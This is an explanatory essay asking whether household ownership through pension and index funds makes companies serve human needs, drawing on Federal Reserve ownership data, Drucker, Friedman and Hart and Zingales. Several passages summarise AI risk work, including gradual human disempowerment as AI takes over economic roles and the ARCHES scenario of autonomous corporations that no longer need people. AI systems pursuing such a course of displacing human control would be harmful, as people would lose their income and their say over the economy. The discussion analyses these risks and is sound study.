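# Does household ownership through pension and index funds keep companies serving human needs?

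## The claim that savers are the final owners of companies

Pension funds, index funds and the firms that run them are among the biggest shareholders of most large listed companies. They invest other people's money, and many of those people are employees saving for retirement. People often claim on this basis that companies ultimately belong to ordinary savers and so serve ordinary people's needs. The claim matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies and other institutions, more than private individuals, decide what AI systems work on. If savers own the companies, the instructions that AI systems receive would seem to reflect human needs.

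### From a retirement contribution to an instruction

Suppose a hospital technician in the United States pays part of her salary into a retirement account each month and has built up $100,000. The money is in an index fund, which holds shares in every company on a published list in proportion to each company's market value. If a health insurer accounts for a thousandth of the list's total value, $100 of her savings is in the insurer. At $100 a share, that is one share.

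A share gives its holder a claim on profits, the money left after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. The company may pay some of this to shareholders as a dividend. It may also keep and invest the money, in which case shareholders gain if the share price rises. A share normally also carries a vote, mainly to elect the board of directors, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive. The holder can also sell the share.

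In the technician's case, different parties hold these rights. If the insurer pays a dividend of $2 a share, her account receives the $2, less fees, along with any rise in the share's price. That makes her the beneficial owner, the person who receives the gains from a share, whoever holds it or votes it. But the fund is the legal holder, and the asset manager, a firm such as BlackRock or Vanguard that invests other people's money, usually votes the share. If the insurer has 500 million shares and the asset manager votes 40 million of them on behalf of all its customers, her one vote is among those 40 million. An index fund holds whatever is on its list, so it will not sell the insurer's shares because of how the insurer behaves.

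Now the insurer installs an AI system to process medical claims, and a claims director has to decide whether to tell it to settle valid claims as fast as possible or to look for every lawful ground for refusal. The chief executive sets the director's targets. The board judges the chief executive largely on profits and the share price, shareholders elect the board, and the asset manager casts the votes that come with the technician's savings. The ownership chain runs from a saver to a fund, to the fund's manager, to a company's board, and to what the company does.

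The technician has a defined contribution plan, in which she and her employer pay in and her retirement income depends on how the investments do. Under a defined benefit plan, the employer promises a set pension, and a pension fund holds investments to back the promise. Leatherberry's *Social Insecurity* (1977) explains that each year's contribution is the sum that will produce the promised income if the assumptions about interest and length of life are right. If the investments do better than assumed, the pension does not automatically rise, and the employer can usually pay in less. If they do worse, the employer has to make up the difference. A worker with a defined benefit pension therefore has a much weaker stake in the insurer's profits than the technician has, although people commonly count both as owners. The chain between worker and company is also longer, because the pension fund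 is an asset owner, an institution that holds savings for its members, and may hire asset managers to invest them.

### Drucker's "pension fund socialism"

Peter Drucker, a writer on management, made the best-known version of this claim in his 1976 book *The Unseen Revolution*. He wrote that American employees already owned at least 25 percent of the country's share capital through their pension funds, which was "more than enough for control", and that they would own at least half by 1985. He traced the change to the pension fund that General Motors set up in 1950. He defined socialism as workers' ownership of the means of production, and so concluded that the United States was more socialist than any other country, including the Soviet Union. CAIA, an association of investment professionals, interprets his term "pension fund socialism" as irony aimed at Marx.

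*America's unseen revolution* (Fischer, 1976) took up the subject in *Harper's* within weeks of the book's publication. Reviewers were unsure that "owner" was the right word. Bruce-Briggs, in *The New Investors*, complained that Drucker gave no sources for his ownership figures. He pointed out that employees had a fixed claim on a pension fund, much like an annuity, and no control over it. He also noted that a company's fund buys shares in other companies, so a widget maker would be owned by employees elsewhere rather than by its own workers.

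Leatherberry, a law professor, accepted that workers owned a substantial part of American business but denied that this amounted to control. Many separate pension funds would have to pool their votes to change any one company's policy, and he thought management far more likely to get its way than unorganised trustees. He added that workers who did gain control might not see their interests as Drucker did.

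Although Drucker talked of control, he conceded in a chapter of the book, *The Political Lessons and Political Issues of Pension Fund Socialism*, that the change had so far had very little effect on American institutions or on who held power. He also thought that pension funds sought the best return and did not want to supervise managers, which left managers accountable to no one. As a remedy, he proposed putting professional directors on company boards, along with representatives of employees and consumers.

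Migué, an economist, replied in *Pension Fund Socialism* that there was nothing to remedy. Investors who dislike a company's results can sell their shares and put the money elsewhere, and rivals inside and outside the company compete to replace managers who perform badly. Migué added that professional funds with large stakes have more reason to study companies than 25 million individual shareholders did, so their arrival should have given owners more control over managers. This is a serious answer to the charge that managers do as they please, but it shows at most that they pursue profit, which is narrower than pursuing what workers want. The argument also relies on investors selling when they dislike a company's results, which index funds, now the intermediary between many savers and companies, do not do.

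Fifteen years after the book, Drucker reported in *The Governance of Corporations* that institutional investors, mostly pension funds, held close to 40 percent of the common stock of large American companies, less than the half he had forecast for 1985. The publisher's description of the 1996 reissue, *The Pension Fund Revolution*, presents the funds as the controlling owners of America's large companies. But Drucker remarks in a passage collected in *The Daily Drucker* that even the largest fund holds far too little of any one company to control it. Both statements can be true, because funds that could together outvote any management may have no practical way to coordinate.

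Later writers have disagreed over the same question. The Wilson Quarterly's *Pension Fund Socialism* summarises a 1996 article by the British writer Richard Minns, who put the world's pension assets at $10 trillion in 1994 and complained that the one thing the new worker-owners lacked was control. A blogger on shareholder voting was harsher in Labour and Capital's *The challenge (to unions) of pension fund 'socialism'* (2019), arguing that most of the influence that comes with share ownership had gone to asset managers. From the other side of politics, Utopia, You Are Standing in It's *Piketty and pension fund socialism* (2014) treats any attack on capitalism as an attack on ordinary workers' retirement savings.

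### Why AI raises the question again

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, describes AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task with limited resources in a limited time. Much of the early worry about advanced AI had instead concerned a single powerful system with goals of its own. A translation system, Drexler's standard example, might need vast knowledge of the world to work well, but it would still only turn one text into another. Developing new services is itself a service, so in his account AI could become extremely capable in general without any one system pursuing open-ended aims.

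If Drexler is right, the goals come from whoever makes the request. In his preface, he writes that the approach draws attention to what humans might choose to do with AI. He also observed that a bounded service has no use for aims such as acquiring ever more resources, but the organisations that use such services may well pursue them. A claims system that does exactly what the insurer asks is only as good for patients as the insurer's request. In a later essay on AI Prospects, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he adds that the method resembles how institutions already work: competing systems draft plans, people choose among them, and specialised systems carry out the parts.

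Drexler expects senior people to keep making strategic decisions themselves. He argues that these decisions carry high stakes, that speed matters less for them than for tactical ones, and that people can judge the advice AI systems give. The exception is when more powerful people remove a decision maker they no longer trust. In a company, those people are the board and the shareholders who elect it, so the chain of ownership matters a good deal in his model.

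Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, disagree with Drexler on this point. They think competition will push companies to hand real authority to AI systems, because companies that keep close human oversight will be slower and will lose business. The disagreement is about whether a company loses more from the delays of human review than it gains from avoiding mistakes. Neither side offers measurements. Drexler bases his view on the nature of strategic decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues base theirs on the pressures on firms.

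Their larger argument is about why economies serve people at all. Buying a cup of coffee is easy in a rich country because farmers, hauliers, baristas and others earn a living by supplying it, and because the customer has money, mostly from her own work. They put consumer spending at about 70 percent of American economic output and payments for labour at about 60 percent. On this view, the economy meets human wants because it depends on human work and spending, though nobody designed it to do so. If AI systems replace human labour, workers no longer receive most of the money, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

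Kulveit and colleagues discuss ownership only briefly. They allow that people might go on benefiting from growth through owning capital, government redistribution or a universal basic income, and might even stay wealthy while their influence shrank. Their examples of how people deliberately steer the economy include boycotts, strikes and donations but not shareholder voting, though they don't present the list as complete. Anyone who believes that savers are the final owners may think this leaves something out. Labour now takes about 60 percent of output on the paper's figures, and if that share falls toward zero, most of what workers lose goes to the owners of capital. If those owners are ordinary households, their income need not disappear, because it could come from capital instead of wages.

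Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, earlier described how an economy might stop needing people. In their scenario, idealistic founders set up autonomous corporations, which run without human managers, to make fields such as finance or manufacturing more transparent or efficient. Similar corporations later move into mining, oil drilling and forestry and supply the others with raw materials. Eventually a group of them can sustain and expand an economy without people. Humanity then loses its "trade leverage" because the corporations need nothing that people can offer. People can no longer bargain over the resources the corporations use or the waste they release. Critch and Krueger think humanity could survive an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming, though they consider it bleak. They see the danger to human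 survival in the next step, when the machines can do without people altogether. They present this as a possibility to guard against, not a forecast. They also do not say who would own the corporations' shares, which is the first thing a defender of the ownership claim would ask.

### Four premises and two readings

Laid out in full, the claim that household ownership keeps companies serving human needs has four premises.

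1. Ordinary households own the companies. They must receive a large part of the gains, including the gains of the companies that matter most for AI.
2. Owners' interests match human needs. What is good for people as shareholders must also be good for them as patients, workers and neighbours, and good for people who own no shares.
3. Intermediaries pass those interests on. Pension funds and asset managers must carry what savers want to the boards of companies, along with the money flowing the other way.
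4. The arrangement lasts. Households must keep their place as owners, and the rights that go with it, even if AI-run firms, companies whose management decisions are made mostly by AI systems, build up capital faster than households do.

The premises can fail separately. Suppose the technician is also the insurer's customer, and the AI system wrongly refuses her $400 claim. The refusal costs her as much as two hundred years of dividends on her one share. Here the first premise holds, since she owns part of the insurer, but the second fails.

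Which premises must hold depends on what ownership is supposed to achieve. On the weak reading, ownership gives people income. The technician receives her $2 and spends it, and to earn it, companies have to sell her something she wants. This reading requires the first and fourth premises but only part of the third, since the funds only have to pass on the money. The second premise matters less because she can meet her needs by spending, although people who own no shares get no income from them.

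On the strong reading of the claim, savers' ownership directs what companies do. The insurer's claims director, for example, gives a different instruction because the owners are savers like the technician. This reading requires all four premises to be true, and the third to be true without qualification.

Evidence that savers receive income from companies is often used as evidence that they direct those companies. Drucker made this step when he called a quarter of the shares "more than enough for control", and his reviewers objected to it. The blog post that equates attacks on capitalism with attacks on workers' savings supports only the weak reading, that savers receive the income, since it shows just that many people would lose money. If households own enough, the weak reading answers Kulveit and colleagues' worry that people will lose their income as wages fall. It does not answer their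 other worry, that people with plenty to spend may still lose their say over what the economy is for. In Critch and Krueger's scenario even the income is uncertain, because corporations that need nothing from people would go on paying dividends only if something still obliged them to.

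## How much company stock ordinary households own

Most American families own some stock, but a small minority own most of it. People who debate the first premise, that ordinary households own the companies, often cite only one of these facts. Companies pay dividends and count votes per share, so a household's gains and voting power depend on how much stock it owns.

### Counting owners

Every three years the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, surveys several thousand families about what they own and owe. It adds an extra sample of wealthy families, because a few people hold so much of certain assets that an ordinary sample could miss them. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) presents the newest results, released in October 2026. Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026) reports that 56 percent of families owned stock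 in 2025, down from 58 percent in 2022. This includes stock held through retirement accounts and mutual funds, including index funds. The often-quoted figure of over 60 percent fits Gallup's polls of individual adults better than the Federal Reserve's survey of families.

A family with $50 in a retirement account counts the same in that 56 percent as the founder of a large company. Far fewer families hold shares in their own names. The proportion rose from 15.2 percent in 2019 to 21 percent in 2022, then fell to 19 percent in 2025. Beren puts the median holding among these direct owners at $30,000 and the mean at $524,300. If nine families each had $30,000 of shares and a tenth had $5 million, the median would be $30,000 and the mean $527,000, which is roughly the pattern in the survey.

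Stock ownership also differs by race and ethnicity. Pew Research Center's *A booming U.S. stock market doesn't benefit all racial and ethnic groups* (2024) used the 2022 survey and found that 66 percent of White families owned stock directly or indirectly, compared with 39 percent of Black families and 28 percent of Hispanic families. Among families that owned stock, the median holding was $67,800 for White families, $24,500 for Hispanic families and $16,500 for Black families.

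### Where $100 of extra profit goes

The Federal Reserve also estimates how the dollar value of stock is divided among households. Its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that staff take the national total for each kind of asset and use the survey to divide it among households ranked by wealth. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, the wealthiest 1 percent of households held 50.2 percent of these assets in the third quarter of 2025, the next 9 percent held 37.2 percent, the next 40 percent held 11.6 percent, and the bottom half held 1.1 percent.

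If companies earn an extra $100 and pay it to American households in proportion to these holdings, about $50 goes to the top 1 percent, $37 to the next 9 percent, $12 to the next 40 percent and $1 to the bottom half. In the Fed's figures, the top tenth owns a little over 87 percent of household stock. Press reports often give its share as about 90 percent, which would leave the next 40 percent with $9 instead of $12.

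The groups differ in size, so it helps to imagine a town of 100 households that mirrors the country and receives $10,000 in extra profit, an average of $100 per household.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of stock | Each household receives | Average stock per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 | 50.2% | about $5,000 | about $20 million |
| Next 9 | 37.2% | about $410 | about $1.7 million |
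| Next 40 | 11.6% | about $29 | about $118,000 |
| Remaining 50 | 1.1% | about $2 | about $9,000 |

The last column is calculated from a total of about $54.5 trillion in stock and roughly 134 million households. The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* implies that total, since it gives the next 9 percent $20.3 trillion of stock in that quarter. Ownership is just as uneven within the top group. The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* shows $13.3 trillion for the richest thousandth, which is about $24 of every $100 of stock, or around $99 million per household.

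Later figures are much the same. Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, puts the top 1 percent's share of stock and funds at about 51 percent in the second quarter of 2026. For the same quarter, Market Realist's *Felix Nikolas Prehn* cites a paper that puts the bottom half's share at only 0.6 percent. The article reads like publicity for the paper's author, and the Fed's own figure had stayed at 1.0 or 1.1 percent for more than a year, so such a sudden drop needs better evidence. On either figure, the bottom half owns about $1 or less of every $100 in stock and funds.

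These figures are estimates. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* extrapolates from the 2022 survey for later quarters, and its newest quarterly release, in September 2026, came out before the 2025 survey did. In March 2024 the Fed corrected an error in how it split stock between groups, so reports that use earlier data may have the wrong split. "Stock" here includes shares in privately held corporations, which an ordinary saver's index fund does not hold, and the total also includes some mutual funds that own bonds.

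### Workplace pensions

A larger omission from the table is workplace pensions, which the Fed treats as a separate kind of wealth. The technician's $100,000 is therefore missing, and counting such pensions would strengthen the case for the ownership claim.

Workplace accounts are much more evenly spread. Households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles held 10.6 percent of the money in defined contribution plans at the start of 2026, and the richest 0.1 percent held another 1.2 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* and *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*. The top 1 percent therefore have about 12 percent of this money, compared with half of the stock outside workplace plans.

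This is mostly because contributions come out of wages, often with an addition from the employer, and US law caps what a worker can put in each year. A surgeon can contribute more than a technician, but not a thousand times more. The largest fortunes usually come from founding or inheriting a company rather than from payroll contributions.

To add these accounts to the $100 example, suppose for illustration that workplace plans hold another $20 of stock for every $100 that households hold outside them, and that this stock is distributed among households in the same way as the plans' balances. The top 1 percent would then own about 44 percent of the total instead of 50. If the plans held as much stock as households own outside them, which is far more than they do, the top 1 percent would still own 31 percent. Workplace saving broadens ownership, but it would have to be several times larger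 to make the typical household a major owner.

Workplace plans may also explain part of a long decline in the share of stock held by households between the median and the top tenth. In the Federal Reserve series, these households had 17.2 percent of stock in 1989, 21.2 percent in 2002 and 11.6 percent at the start of 2026. Some of that fall could be families putting into retirement plans what they would once have put into shares, which the series would record as a loss. The group's percentage also rose while share prices were falling, in 2000–02 and 2007–09. A long rise in prices tends to lower it, because the richest households have the most stock to begin with.

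Defined benefit pensions are harder to classify. The Fed counts them as household wealth, at the present value of the benefits members have earned so far. But members are promised set benefits, so when a fund's shares do well, the employer normally gains by paying in less. That gain goes to taxpayers if the employer is a city or state, and to shareholders, who are mostly the people at the top of the table, if it is a listed company.

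Pension members bear some risk of loss, since an employer can go bankrupt while its pension fund is short of money. On the whole, though, they are like lenders whose loan is secured by shares. Under the weak reading of the claim, that ownership gives people income, these pension promises should not count as owning companies, though they are valuable to the people who have them. They count for more under the strong reading, that savers direct companies, because the fund's trustees can vote its shares regardless of who gets the gains.

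### Shareholders other than American households

The $100 example assumed that every dollar went to an American household, but a good part of it would not. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2020 that foreign investors held about 40 percent of US company stock. Retirement accounts of all kinds held about 30 percent. American households held most of the rest in ordinary taxable accounts, directly or through mutual funds, and non-profits such as universities and foundations held a small part. The foreign figure includes American subsidiaries that foreign companies own outright, so the foreign share of listed companies alone is lower.

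If $40 of the $100 goes abroad and the remaining $60 is divided in the proportions above, the next 40 percent of households get about $7 and the bottom half get about 66 cents. Including retirement accounts would raise both amounts somewhat, and subtracting the non-profits' portion would lower them.

Money that goes abroad can still belong to ordinary people. Foreign investors in the United States include Dutch nurses' pension funds as well as billionaires. Ownership statistics normally identify the country a holding comes from but include little about who ultimately owns it. Finding out how widely foreign ownership is spread requires looking at how people in other countries save.

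### Other countries

Australia has gone furthest in making workers shareholders. Since 1992 employers have had to pay a percentage of almost every employee's wages into a retirement account that the employee owns. The rate has been 12 percent since July 2025. The funds put much of the money into Australian and foreign shares, so an Australian shop assistant is much more likely than an American one to own part of a bank or a technology company. Her stake is still proportional to her wages, and people who spend years outside paid work or work for themselves can end up with little.

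Pension coverage in the Netherlands has long been nearly as wide, but it has a different legal form. Most Dutch employees belong to a fund for their industry, and together these funds hold assets larger than the country's yearly economic output. For decades the funds aimed to pay a set pension, so their members were closer to lenders than to owners, although funds could withhold inflation increases or cut benefits after bad years. A 2023 law requires the funds to move by 2028 to contracts in which each member's pension follows investment returns. This change is making Dutch workers more like owners, while the funds' portfolios stay much the same.

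Norwegians own company stock through the state, without having to save individually. The state puts its oil and gas revenue into the Government Pension Fund Global, which owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares and is worth more than 3 million kroner for each resident. Despite its name, the fund pays no pensions and nobody has an account in it. The government draws on it for the general budget, at a rate meant to match its expected real return of about 3 percent a year. A Norwegian who has never bought a share benefits through schools and hospitals at least as much as a wealthy neighbour does. Few arrangements would spread the gains from companies better, but Norwegians own the fund as citizens, so their influence over it comes through voting in elections.

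Germany is also rich, but it pays most pensions out of current workers' contributions, so a typical German worker's retirement depends far more on future wages and taxes than on share prices. In India and Nigeria, most people work informally and have no funded pension. The leading AI companies sell to people in all of these countries, and a large majority of the people they affect have no stake in them through any fund. This is a serious gap in the first premise, because the claim is about human needs, not just the needs of American or Australian savers.

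### The case that ownership is spreading

Defenders can answer that these figures are a snapshot and that the trend is in their favour. One reason is automatic enrolment, which puts new employees in the pension plan unless they opt out. Britain began to require this in 2012, and the proportion of eligible employees saving in a workplace pension rose from a little over half to nearly nine in ten within a decade. In the United States, a 2022 law requires most new 401(k) plans, the standard defined contribution plan, to enrol workers automatically from 2025. Contributions must start at 3 percent of pay or more and rise each year to at least 10 percent. Plans that already existed are exempt, as are very small and very young firms.

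The British experience suggests that the inertia that kept many people out of pension saving can be just as effective at keeping them in. The American rule is too recent to have affected the 2025 survey, in which the share of families owning stock fell. If the rule works, it will at first add many small accounts, which will raise the number of owners much faster than the share of stock they own.

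Defenders also point out that stocks make up a record share of household wealth. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that they were 33 percent of the household sector's total wealth at the end of 2025, against about 30 percent in 2021 and 27 percent at the height of the internet boom in 2000. Market Realist puts them at 48.2 percent of the sector's financial assets by mid-2026, the highest since the series began in 1945. Beren notes that the real value of families' stock rose in every income group between 2022 and 2025, so the gains reached families below the top income group too.

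But these records describe how much of the nation's wealth is in stock, whoever owns it. If the top tenth's shares double in value and nobody else buys any, the proportion still rises to a new high. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, stock held by households between the 90th and 99th percentiles rose from $20.6 trillion to $24.0 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve. That is a gain of about $285,000 per household in three months, more than twice the total stock the average household in the next group down held in late 2025, excluding workplace plans.

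Some ordinary employees have also built up large retirement savings. CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S* reports that the number of 401(k) accounts worth at least $1 million at Fidelity, a large plan manager, had reached a record 769,000 by mid-2026, and that employees were contributing at record rates. Fidelity is only one manager, but 769,000 accounts is well under 1 percent of the number of American households. The same report says about a fifth of households were behind on their debts in 2025, and those households are unlikely to be building up shares.

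A better defence is that wealth depends on age. Many households in the bottom half are young and will own more later, so a single year's figures make lifetime ownership look more unequal than it is. The survey partly supports this. CBS News reports a median net worth of $33,000 for families headed by someone under 35 and $504,000 for those headed by someone 75 or over. But age does not explain how much the top 1 percent own. Even after a lifetime of saving, the typical family in the oldest group has a net worth, including its house, of about a fortieth of the top 1 percent's average stockholding.

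How much these holdings matter for the weak reading depends on how much income they could provide. Suppose a household can draw 4 percent of its stock each year without running it down. Leaving out workplace accounts, the average household in the bottom half would get about $360 a year, and the average household between the median and the top tenth about $4,700. Replacing $40,000 of lost wages at the same rate would take $1 million of stock. To reach that, the middle group's holdings would have to grow more than eightfold, or rather less if workplace accounts are included, and the bottom half's more than a hundredfold.

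## When higher profits leave savers worse off

Even if households owned far more stock than they do, a rise in profits could still hurt them as workers, customers or neighbours of companies. The second premise, that owners' interests match human needs, is most likely to hold when a company's decisions affect its owners only through the value of their shares.

People who say that companies do what their owners want may mean that companies try to raise the share price. They may mean that companies pursue shareholder welfare, which is everything shareholders care about, including their interests as workers, consumers and citizens. Or they may mean that companies serve human needs, including those of people who own no shares. A decision can raise the share price while leaving shareholders as a group, and everyone else, worse off.

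### Why owners might all want the highest share price

The best case for the premise comes from the Fisher separation theorem, whose reasoning the American economist Irving Fisher worked out in *The Theory of Interest* (1930). Suppose two sisters each own half of a printing firm that has $100,000 in cash. The firm can pay the cash out now, or it can buy a press that will bring in $121,000 in a year. The older sister wants to spend now and the younger wants to save. Anyone can borrow or lend at 10 percent.

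Both sisters do better if the firm buys the press, even though the older wants to spend now and the younger wants to wait. The right to $121,000 in a year is worth $110,000 today, so each half of the firm is worth $55,000. The older sister can sell her half, or borrow against it, and spend $55,000 now instead of the $50,000 she would get from a payout. The younger can wait and collect $60,500, whereas a $50,000 payout would grow to only $55,000 in the bank. If the press were going to bring in $105,000, it would be worth about $95,500 today, and both sisters would want the payout. In both cases, the manager can ignore when each sister wants to spend and choose whatever makes the firm worth most.

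But a company's decision can affect an owner in other ways. Her total gain, in money terms, is

gain = s × ΔV + ΔW − ΔP − H

Here s is the fraction of the company she owns, ΔV is the change in the company's value, ΔW is the change in her pay, ΔP is the rise in the cost of what she buys, and H is any harm the decision does her directly, such as illness from smoke. If the last three terms are zero, every owner gains when the company's value rises, however small her stake, so all owners favor decisions that raise it.

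The theorem needs three conditions. Markets must be complete, meaning that people can trade money today for money at any later date and in any circumstance. If nobody would lend to the older sister or buy her half, she would have a reason to oppose the press. The company must also be a price-taker, too small for its choices to move prices or wages. Hart and Zingales (2017) point out in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that a General Motors shareholder who buys cars may want the company to charge less, and one who works there may want it to pay more, even if profits fall. Finally, the company must do no harm that its owners suffer or care about.

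The economist Milton Friedman (1970) made the political case for profit in *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits*. He wrote that an executive is an employee of the owners and must run the business as they wish. He thought they would generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. He argued that an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is in effect taxing other people and deciding how to spend the money, although nobody elected him to do either. The executive also has no special knowledge of social problems, and the owners may well dismiss him. Shareholders who want to reduce pollution can spend their own dividends on it.

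Friedman's position is more qualified than its reputation suggests. Elrick and Thies call him a "convenient foil" for people who want business to do more than make money, and they note that the famous title wording appears only once in his writings. He accepted that owners might set up a company for another purpose, such as running a hospital, and he did not object to sole proprietors giving up profit for a cause, since the money was their own.

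### When preventing harm is cheaper than repairing it

Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman that managers should do what shareholders want, but they think he was too quick to equate that with maximizing market value. The ultimate shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for free-range chicken or an electric car. If a woman would spend $100 of her own money to cut pollution damage by $120, they ask why she would not want a company she partly owns to do the same.

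Friedman answers that the company should earn the $100 and let her spend it. Whether that works depends on how much it would cost to get the same result outside the company. Suppose a factory earns an extra $100 by dumping waste that does $120 of damage. If its shareholders could have the river cleaned up for $80, they should let the factory dump, pay for the cleaning and keep $20. If cleaning the river costs $300, the extra $100 won't cover it, and they would do better to tell the factory not to dump, since the damage exceeds the profit.

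Hart and Zingales call harms of the second kind inseparable from the company's business. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the type used in mass shootings. Shareholders who worry about shootings could donate their extra profit to gun control, but Walmart may do more good for the same money by not selling the magazines. Individuals cannot reverse many other business activities, such as drilling for oil. Shareholders can give to charity just as well as the company can, so on corporate donations Hart and Zingales side with Friedman.

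In Hart and Zingales's model, a shareholder weighs the profit at stake against the harm to others, counting each dollar of harm as some fraction of a dollar of her own. Suppose a company can earn $150 and cause $60 of damage, or earn $100 and cause none. The clean option costs shareholders $50 and spares other people $60 of damage, so a shareholder votes for it if she counts a dollar of harm as more than about 83 cents. The model assumes that she feels responsible only for the part of the harm that matches her stake, so the size of her stake cancels out, and small and large shareholders who care equally about others vote the same way.

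In this model, the clean option wins if the median shareholder cares enough. But companies count votes by share, so if American households voted their own stock, the outcome would depend largely on how much the wealthy cared.

Hart and Zingales (2022) write in *The New Corporate Governance* that shareholders have become much more active on environmental and social issues, and that some push for changes that may lower market value. Such behaviour makes little sense if shareholders want only money. Slides by Zingales (2019), also titled *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, give the example of Ed Stack, chief executive of the American retailer Dick's Sporting Goods, who restricted gun sales and said, "I don't really care what the financial implication is". But Stack controlled the company through shares with extra votes, so his case is better evidence of one powerful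 owner's conscience than of what ordinary savers can achieve.

### Amoral drift

Companies may become more ruthless than most of their shareholders would like. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift" and illustrate it with a takeover. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each if it stays clean and $150 if it turns dirty. A buyer who cares only about money offers $130 a share and announces that, if he wins, holdouts will have to sell to him for $110 a share.

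A shareholder who would vote for the clean option owns only a few shares, which will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds, so she doesn't feel responsible for the result. If the bid succeeds, she gets $130 a share by selling and $110 by refusing. If it fails, she still gets $130 by selling and can buy the share back for $100. She sells, and so do the others, even though most of them would have voted against turning the company dirty. The buyer then makes that change and earns $20 on each share.

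No similar force works in the other direction. A buyer who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 for shares that would then be worth $100, and every public-spirited investor would rather someone else took that loss. This asymmetry depends partly on Hart and Zingales's assumption that people get no lasting satisfaction from preventing harm. They note that in an earlier paper by the economist David Baron, people do enjoy giving, and public-spirited buyers take over dirty companies. They also consider shareholders who act only on rules that everyone could follow, as Kant recommended. Such people would refuse the $130, but if people behaved this way, most of the other problems that economists study would disappear too.

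Hart and Zingales concede that this kind of takeover has become rare in the United States. Courts in Delaware, where many large companies are registered, have made it hard to force out remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Companies can also use defences called poison pills, which make a hostile purchase so expensive that a bidder in effect needs to win a shareholder vote. Activist investors, who buy a small stake and press for change, need other shareholders' votes too.

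Hart and Zingales think some drift may remain because directors and fund managers believe that their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the interest of the people whose money they manage, requires them to maximise share value. Martin Shkreli, then head of the drug company Turing, appealed to such a duty after he raised the price of Daraprim fiftyfold. In Hart and Zingales' reading of the law, he was wrong and could safely have kept the price down, if only to protect the company's reputation. This mistaken belief can still push companies towards profit if enough people with votes hold it.

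### Replies to shareholder welfare

One reply is that governments should deal with harms by taxing or banning them, leaving companies free to pursue profit within the rules. Hart and Zingales accept that companies should maximise value if governments did this perfectly. They doubt that governments can, because politics works badly and some standards, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to put into law.

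Friedman anticipated the idea of shareholder votes and objected that shareholders who get a company to support a cause make the other shareholders pay for it against their will. This objection is fair when a policy comes as a surprise. It is weaker when investors can see the policy coming, because they then pay less for the shares, as they do in Hart and Zingales' model of a founder selling a company.

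Another worry is that managers might use ethics as an excuse to please themselves. Hart and Zingales would have shareholders vote on a few broad questions, and only when holders of, say, 5 percent of the shares support a proposal. They admit that a harder problem is that shareholders may disagree so much that no vote gives a sensible result. Maximising value might then be the best practical rule, since almost every shareholder wants more money. They say they know of no evidence that disagreement is that severe, but they don't offer evidence that it is mild either.

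Hart and Zingales show that competition can make shareholders more willing to give up profit for decent conduct, although some people argue that it makes decency unaffordable. Suppose a company sells a million items at $10 each, and an item costs $6 to make the dirty way and $8 the clean way. Staying clean costs shareholders $2 million in profit. If dirty rivals push the price down to $7, the clean method loses money and the company would have to close, but the dirty method would earn only $1 million. Shareholders now give up half as much by refusing to use the dirty method, so they are more willing to refuse. Workers who would lose their jobs may not want the company to make that choice, and Hart and Zingales acknowledge that they have left out what workers gain from the company's survival. They also raise the case of two competing firms, in which a clean company may lose its customers to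 a dirty rival that does the damage anyway.

### A household with a wage and a fund

Hart and Zingales' main model deals with harm to outsiders, but shareholders can also be harmed, most obviously through their pay. Suppose a household earns $60,000 a year and has $50,000 in an index fund. If companies automate a great deal of work, and this raises the value of the fund by 10 percent and cuts the household's pay by 20 percent, the household gains $5,000 on its fund and loses $12,000 a year in wages.

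The household gains the $5,000 only once, because a share price already reflects the profits that investors expect in later years, but the wage loss recurs. To break even over a single year, the household would need $120,000 in the fund. If the loss lasted ten years, it would need $1.2 million, or a little under $1 million if it discounted later losses at 4 percent a year. An owner with $2 million in the fund and no wage to lose gains $200,000.

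Suppose that owner belongs to a group with 30 such households and 10 others that earn the same but own no shares. The group votes on whether to automate, with one vote per dollar of stock.

| | One owner with $2 million | 30 households with $50,000 each | 10 households with no shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| One-time gain on shares | $200,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Wages lost each year | $0 | $360,000 | $120,000 |

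The owner votes yes, everyone else with shares votes no, and the proposal passes. The owner would still outvote 39 such households. Share value rises by $350,000, so the decision is a success by that measure. Counting lost wages, however, shareholders as a group are $10,000 worse off after one year and lose another $360,000 in each later year. Including the ten households that own no shares, the first-year loss is $130,000.

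More equal ownership would help, but it would not be enough if people vote on one company at a time. Suppose there are a million identical households, each with $60,000 in wages and $50,000 in a fund that holds a thousand companies. Each company employs a thousand of the households. If one company automates, every household's fund rises by $5, and the company's own workers lose $12,000 each a year. At every company, 999 of every 1,000 shareholders work somewhere else and gain if it automates, so all the proposals pass. Every household then gains $5,000 once and loses $12,000 every year. If the same people could vote on all the proposals together, they would unanimously reject them.

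Shareholders of the kind Hart and Zingales describe might stop this. Under their assumptions, a voter at one company weighs her $5 gain against her portion of the harm to its workers, which is $12 in the first year. She votes no if she values a stranger's lost dollar at more than about 42 cents of her own. Investors who own the whole market face a similar problem when companies in their portfolio harm each other.

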